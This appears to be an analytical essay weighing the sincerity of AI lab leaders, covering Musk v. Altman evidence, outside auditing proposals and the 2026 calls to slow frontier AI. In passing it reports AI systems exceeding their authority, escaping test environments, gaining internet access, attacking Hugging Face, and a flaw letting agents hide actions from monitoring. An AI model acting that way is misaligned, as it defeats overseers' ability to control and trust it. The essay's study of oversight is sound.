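Lawyers choose documents to win cases. Suppose two labs each have a million internal messages, and one in 1,000 is damning at the first lab, compared with one in 100 at the second. At either lab, a lawyer could find fifty damning messages to show a jury. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about one at the first lab and about ten at the second. The exhibits in *Musk v. Altman* resemble the lawyer's fifty, and nobody outside knows what the rest of the files are like. OpenAI could present its own exhibits, which helps, but they are a selection too.

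Musk also competes with OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had pushed for a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. His motives don't make the emails less genuine, but they affected which emails his lawyers looked for.

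Many of the witnesses had interests as well. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei now run rival AI companies, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Amodei wrote his notes before he founded Anthropic, and Sutskever compiled his messages before he founded his company. A complaint written at the time deserves more weight than one recalled after years of competition. Their complaints are also similar, but colleagues in a quarrel influence one another, so outsiders shouldn't count each complaint as independent confirmation.

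Testimony is more convincing when it hurts the side that called the witness. Campbell testified for Musk that Musk's own company was probably worse. Murati accused Altman of deceiving her, but she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to explain more fully why it had dismissed him. Sutskever spent months gathering evidence against Altman, then voted to bring him back and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Both may have feared that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, as Murati testified. But colleagues who thought he had no real interest in safety would have had strong reason to let him go.

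News reports of sworn testimony can be unreliable. Bloomberg wrote that Murati had described Musk as "creating chaos" among top executives, while the Khaleej Times attributed the chaos to Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better. Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's testimony implies that the Superalignment team closed at the end of 2024, but OpenAI dissolved it that May. Anyone relying on these details should check the transcript.

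Written records can mislead too. In 2019 Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the company's new for-profit structure. According to notes from the time, reported in the *New Yorker* and cited by thezvi, he voted against it, but the minutes recorded an abstention after a lawyer warned that his dissent might invite further investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining and supplied the minutes as proof. People sometimes write minutes with a future investigator in mind, so minutes aren't necessarily better evidence than private notes. The inquiry that followed Altman's return in 2023 produced no public written report.

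The trial will probably make later evidence worse. Sutskever sent his material to the directors as disappearing messages because he feared Altman would find out. Now that lab executives have watched lawyers read Brockman's diary in court, they have good reason to write less down, whether or not their safety reasoning is sincere.

The most serious limitation is that only OpenAI has had its records and executives examined this way. Readers know about its disputed safety reviews and its executives' private doubts, but have no comparable files from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If every lab's records look much the same, the trial revealed something about the industry but almost nothing distinctive about Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking-gun document after two weeks of testimony. That is mildly reassuring for OpenAI, because Musk's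 lawyers had a strong incentive to present one.

### Regular access instead of lawsuits

Lawsuits open a company's files only when someone wealthy or badly injured sues, and usually years after the events. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose regular inspections instead. Auditors would verify a lab's claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice. They would interview staff and see confidential material, including records of how the lab allocates computing power and makes decisions. With that access, an auditor could have established within days how much computing power the Superalignment team received, and whether the safety board had reviewed a particular model.

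Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more confidential access and covers the whole organisation, as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, and Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even at the fourth level, auditors would be checking what a company does and knows. They could find an internal risk estimate that contradicts a public claim, as Supran and his colleagues did with Exxon, but they couldn't tell whether an executive had persuaded himself to ignore it.

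Auditors who can draw samples and return every year would solve much of the selection problem, and if they visited every lab, outsiders could compare OpenAI with its rivals. A lab that was keeping its promises would also benefit from admitting them, because it could prove what it now only asserts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to admit embedded outside evaluators, but how much outsiders learn will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish.

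Employees can provide some of the same information if the law protects them. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. European whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. These laws protect reports of danger or illegality, so they probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported only that executives didn't believe their own public argument.

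It isn't yet clear how well the protections work. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) described a lawsuit by a former engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank. If the lawsuit proceeds, his lawyers may obtain the first internal records from a lab other than OpenAI. In October OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported their claim that the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. A company can have good grounds to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information and still benefit from the fear this causes. An outside auditor with access to the personnel files could help establish whether the company treated other breaches the same way.

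Auditors need to be independent too, and many people doubt that the existing evaluators are. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the labs' models for free in their analysis, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics in the industry point to its financial and personal ties with Anthropic and say competitors would never accept it. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, worked with METR on scaling policies in 2023. Several METR employees also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so they helped propose a system that would create demand for their own work.

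There is also evidence in METR's favour. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Chris Painter, one of those co-authors, publicly criticised the state of safety work, though a captured evaluator would have had reason to stay quiet. METR's investigators also published an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents after working in OpenAI's offices. This is weaker evidence, since an evaluator biased towards Anthropic would be happy to embarrass its main rival. A better test would be whether METR is equally severe about similar failures at both companies, but there haven't yet been enough comparable investigations to tell.

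Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between labs and auditors would have to wait before starting work, and a separate body would inspect the auditors. They also want alternatives to labs paying their own auditors, since an auditor who depends on a client's fees has the same kind of stake as the advisers on commission. These rules would exclude some of the few people who know how to test frontier models, so the most independent auditors may at first be less competent.

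Olson reports that some people with ties to Washington are considering setting up their own evaluators. These evaluators might not take money from the labs or have friends there, but they would have political interests. Senior officials have already dismissed the push for oversight as an attempt by the labs to capture their regulators.

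## The 2026 calls to slow down, put to the same tests

In September 2026, leaders who had argued for years that building AI quickly was safer asked for a slower pace. Critics had doubted the old arguments because they were profitable, so they now had to ask whether the new ones were too. By December, outsiders could compare almost three months of conduct with what the leaders had said.

### What Amodei proposed and how his rivals replied

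In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

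Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not propose to stop training, and he thought America should not slow down by more than its lead over China.

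According to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed soon afterwards. That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Altman did promise to match the commitment on evaluators. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. WYSO reported that the offering would move to 2027.

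Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

### What the labs did next

OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. During the pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal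 tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for a law and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, listed the main measures:

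- Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

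On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted labs to show their safeguards were adequate before crossing each successive capability threshold. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

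### Why people suspected a trick

The night Amodei published his first essay, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. Olson reported that Sacks and another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, had repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

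The share offerings raised other suspicions. Training a frontier model is so expensive that postponing it can improve a company's accounts just when investors are reading them. OpenAI had also reportedly considered delaying its offering months earlier because of its valuation, so safety might have been a respectable reason for a delay it wanted anyway.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches by a software developer who has criticised Anthropic since June, links the warnings to the company's commercial interests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI building itself three days after the company filed confidentially for its public offering. Amodei's first essay came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came 11 days after the listing. The developer admits that he can't prove anyone timed the essays around these events. Anthropic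 launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that an essay published in almost any week could have looked suspiciously timed.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered the suspicions in October, distinguishing three cynical explanations for the labs' warnings. The labs might be advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that shut out smaller competitors. He considers all three clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the labs' leaders were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

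For the first point he cites a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These results are evidence about whether AI is dangerous, though people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. They support the leaders' sincerity only indirectly, by showing that people can have the same worry without owning an AI company. They also don't show that Amodei's remedy is right, since someone who fears extinction might consider a six-week delay pointless.

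The leaders' early statements are evidence of sincerity. They don't show whether the fear is correct, because people can hold a mistaken belief for years.

The third point counts mainly against strategic justification. Olson reported that global markets fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and a company that tells the public its product may be catastrophic helps people who want such a ban. But a lab could have been acting strategically even if its strategy failed, and a subtler strategy is plausible. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

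None of Alexander's three points rules out motivated belief. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for his business in the long run. Sacks and Gurley's charge could also be true even if Amodei is sincere, because whether a law would preserve the labs' lead depends on its contents.

### What the labs gave up alone

The labs' actions and proposals are different kinds of evidence, because slowing down alone sets back only the lab that does it, while a rule for everyone also sets back its rivals.

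| Step | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Anthropic, with a similar promise from OpenAI | Evaluators can publish, subject to redactions |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic | A mention in its share prospectus, but not the dates |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | Release dates, but Anthropic decides which models it covers |
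| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Anthropic | Only what evaluators inside can see |
| 11-day training pause | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Whether it comes out, but not the reason |
| Postponed share offering | OpenAI | The date, but not the reason |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | All frontier labs | The text of any bill |
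| Limits on AI relative to people | All frontier labs | Nothing until someone sets a number |

OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence of sincerity. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", but it lasted only 11 days, and more than 15 states were already investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face. Almost any company would have paused after another escape.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice, since Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a few days before the news came out. But customers don't want a model that exceeds its authority, so a company interested only in its reputation might also have held it back.

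OpenAI's postponed offering is the hardest of the sacrifices to interpret. Suppose that a lab with serious safety concerns would postpone 80% of the time, and a lab without them 20%. Postponing would then favour sincerity by four to one. If both labs also had a financial reason to wait, the chances might rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio would fall to 1.5 to one. The reported worry about valuation therefore removes most of the evidence that postponing gave for Altman's explanation, though it doesn't refute it. An internal document showing that the safety concern came first would restore much of that evidence.

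If Altman is right that a company can do safety work better while it is private, then Anthropic took a step in the wrong direction by going public in November. Anthropic could answer that it needs the money to stay at the frontier, which is the falling-behind argument again.

### Whether Anthropic recouped the cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up nearly half its lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that he also called the delays in launching models costly.

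However, UA.News reported that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some, though by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic had also continued to sell new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released ten days before the listing.

The company's reputation was worth a lot of money by then. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and was about $1.3 trillion by the end of November. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company of that value has $80 billion in annual revenue and expects its next model to add 10%. A six-week delay would cost it about $0.9 billion in revenue. If investors' greater trust raised its market value by just 0.1%, shareholders would gain $1.3 billion. The delay would then lose them money only if the company also lost customers or its lead, which is the danger Amodei described.

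Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches is cautious about linking the rise to the announcement, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day. In any case, Anthropic's sincerity depends on what it expected when it decided to delay.

Anthropic had made that decision before the listing. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk to investors and as leadership to everyone else. But a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the disclosure is better evidence that the delay happened than the essay is. If Anthropic had invented the delay for publicity, it would also have had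 little reason to mention it first among the reasons not to buy its shares.

The suspicion about training costs is weak in Anthropic's case, because a prospectus filed in October can't include savings from November. The delay could still make its first results as a listed company look better, but only by moving the expense into the next year. OpenAI's 11-day pause would have saved very little, and the company no longer had an offering to prepare for in 2026.

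### Statements made before the stake existed

Before Anthropic existed, Amodei discussed superintelligence and strategy with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page exchange in 2013. In 2017, also before Anthropic, he hoped that AI developers would cooperate. Anthropic later made a case for competing, but Amodei's 2026 proposal for coordination between labs is closer to his 2017 hope. This is good evidence that the call to slow down didn't begin with the share offering.

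It is weaker evidence about the timing. Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic gave a version of this reason at the time, writing that some dangers might appear only in the largest models.

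But his reason also implies that slowing down became useful once models could act as agents and could deceive, cheat or attack computers. Anthropic was selling coding agents in 2025, more than a year before he called for a slower pace. A defender can say that the evidence became overwhelming only in the summer of 2026, when progress sped up and the agents attacked Hugging Face. A critic can say that Amodei found slowing down useless while his company was catching up and necessary once it was in front. The new evidence and Anthropic's move into the lead came in the same period, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

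Altman also voiced the fear before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. In *Machine Intelligence*, a two-part blog post from early that year, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked for government regulation and safeguards on its development. The post is good evidence that he didn't invent the fear to serve the company, but in a 2023 essay he argued that AGI would be safer if it came early. He wrote in November 2026 that limiting AI was not a natural position for him, which fits the 2023 essay better than the 2015 post.

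### Predictions that outsiders can check

Amodei's botnet warning is for 6 to 12 months from September 2026, or March to September 2027. He gives no probability and describes what a swarm *could* do. If nothing happens by then, he can credit the slowdown, and his critics can say there was never any danger. Evaluators could settle more of this disagreement by testing in a sealed simulation whether a swarm of the latest models can take over a large network.

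His claim that progress had sped up is easier to test. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At that rate, six months now bring about as much progress as a year did before, or 8 to 18 months across METR's range.

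This supports Amodei's premise, with some reservations. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger adds that Claude often seemed to get worse for him during the same period. He may be right, but the quality of the product he used doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can build the next model.

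Sacks also made a prediction, one of the few tests that a critic stated in advance. He wrote that if the labs did not slow down without the government, their call was a trick. Both labs then slowed down to some extent, although OpenAI did so only after another escape. Anyone who would have become more suspicious if the labs had carried on should therefore be less suspicious now, though only slightly if they think the slowdown was small.

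### Promises kept since September

Giving evaluators employee-like access was the only step Anthropic promised to take immediately, so it is the clearest test of whether the company kept its word. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

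METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

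The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the commitment excellent but concluded that the labs had not given the full access they promised. He attributed this partly to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to protect, and that seems fair. A lab that wanted only publicity could have chosen a friendlier or less capable evaluator, or kept a veto. Anthropic made a real concession, though a smaller one than Amodei's phrase had suggested.

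There is less evidence about OpenAI's promise to do the same. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* did describe how its test agents had escaped, which a company concerned only with its image would have preferred to leave out.

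Nobody outside Anthropic is known to check whether it follows the 14-day wait. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. METR could check whether Anthropic is following the rule if the company showed it a log of which jobs used each new model during its first 14 days.

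### What insiders add

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a slowdown at about the same time. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in November Pachocki also asked for shared measures of AI progress. He may have persuaded Altman, or they may have agreed on a common message. Coxon's account of executives who sounded more frightened in private makes it less likely that an agreed message is the full explanation.

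The order of events suggests that lab leaders were also responding to their employees. By September, more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter on slowing automated AI development, and Coxon's resignation had drawn enormous attention four days before Amodei's essay. Leaders who depend on these employees had a reason to agree with them whether or not they were convinced. The employees' support therefore doesn't independently confirm what their leaders believed, but it is still good evidence that people with inside knowledge found the worry reasonable.

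### Rules that would also bind rivals

Calling for a law does little to distinguish someone who believes the falling-behind argument from a company that wants to hold back its rivals, because both should support a common limit. It also carries little risk if the caller expects the government to refuse, as Trump did within days. The November proposal was riskier for Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

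Whether a law freezes the leaders' advantage depends on its design. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and a law makes both wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Both lose the same time, so the lead stays at three months. If the law instead stops each lab at a fixed capability level until that lab proves its safeguards, the lead shrinks while the leader waits there, unless the leader can prove its safeguards sooner. Gurley and Sacks's complaint therefore applies more to the waiting period Amodei wants than to the thresholds OpenAI proposed.

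Fixed costs also favour large companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Amodei's law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small companies but not a new one challenging the leading labs.

Other parts of his proposal don't look like an attempt at capture. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with it. A company that wanted to control its regulators would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

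Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for something closer to the opposite. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the language on state rules.

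This is the episode's best evidence for the suspicion, because it compares what a company said in public with what it asked for in private. It isn't conclusive, since lobbyists sometimes write a weak bill because they think a strong one can't pass, and Anthropic may have changed its mind after people criticised the draft. The comparison also rests on one hostile blogger's summary of Politico's reporting. The October draft will look like a bad compromise if Anthropic now supports a bill that lets states go further, but if its lobbyists keep asking Congress to override the states, Amodei's essay will look like it was written for effect.

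Capture also explains only part of the leaders' behaviour. Alberto thought two American companies dominated progress at the frontier and the others would find it hard to catch up. If he was right, freezing that lead would have left Musk's company and Google DeepMind behind. Musk and Hassabis still supported Amodei, although their social media posts didn't commit them to anything.

### What this means for the earlier case for speed

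The calls to slow down weaken one part of the earlier case, the prediction that gradual releases would give researchers and governments time to adapt. Amodei now says risk prevention needs more time to keep up with capabilities. That counts against the prediction, but not necessarily against the people who made it. Altman had promised to change his plans if the balance of risks shifted, and anyone who expected him always to say it hadn't shifted yet was wrong.

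The leaders kept their other arguments. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because he thinks people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the field while trying to raise everybody's standards, but says Anthropic's record validates the strategy despite many mistakes. Thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every country and company. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause because he worries about rivals, which a treaty could address, or because he wants to keep building whatever they do.

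People who distrust the labs should apply the same standard to speed and to caution. If they read a launch as greed and a delay as good marketing, nothing a lab does could count in its favour. If they discount an argument for speed because it is profitable, they should also discount a profitable argument for rules that burden competitors. Sacks and Gurley need the same scrutiny, since venture capitalists can also profit when nobody slows the industry down.

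Alexander's three points defend the sincerity of the lab leaders' fear much better than they defend the leaders' earlier confidence that building quickly was the right response. The survey he cites supports concern about AI, but it doesn't show that most experts think slowing down would be more dangerous. Amodei feared superintelligence before he had a company, but he argued for competing at the frontier only once he was running one. And it isn't foolish for a company to argue that its own speed makes the world safer, because investors reward that speed.

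Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It could publish its criteria for sufficient progress beforehand, and METR, which already has staff inside the company, could report whether Anthropic had met them when training began.
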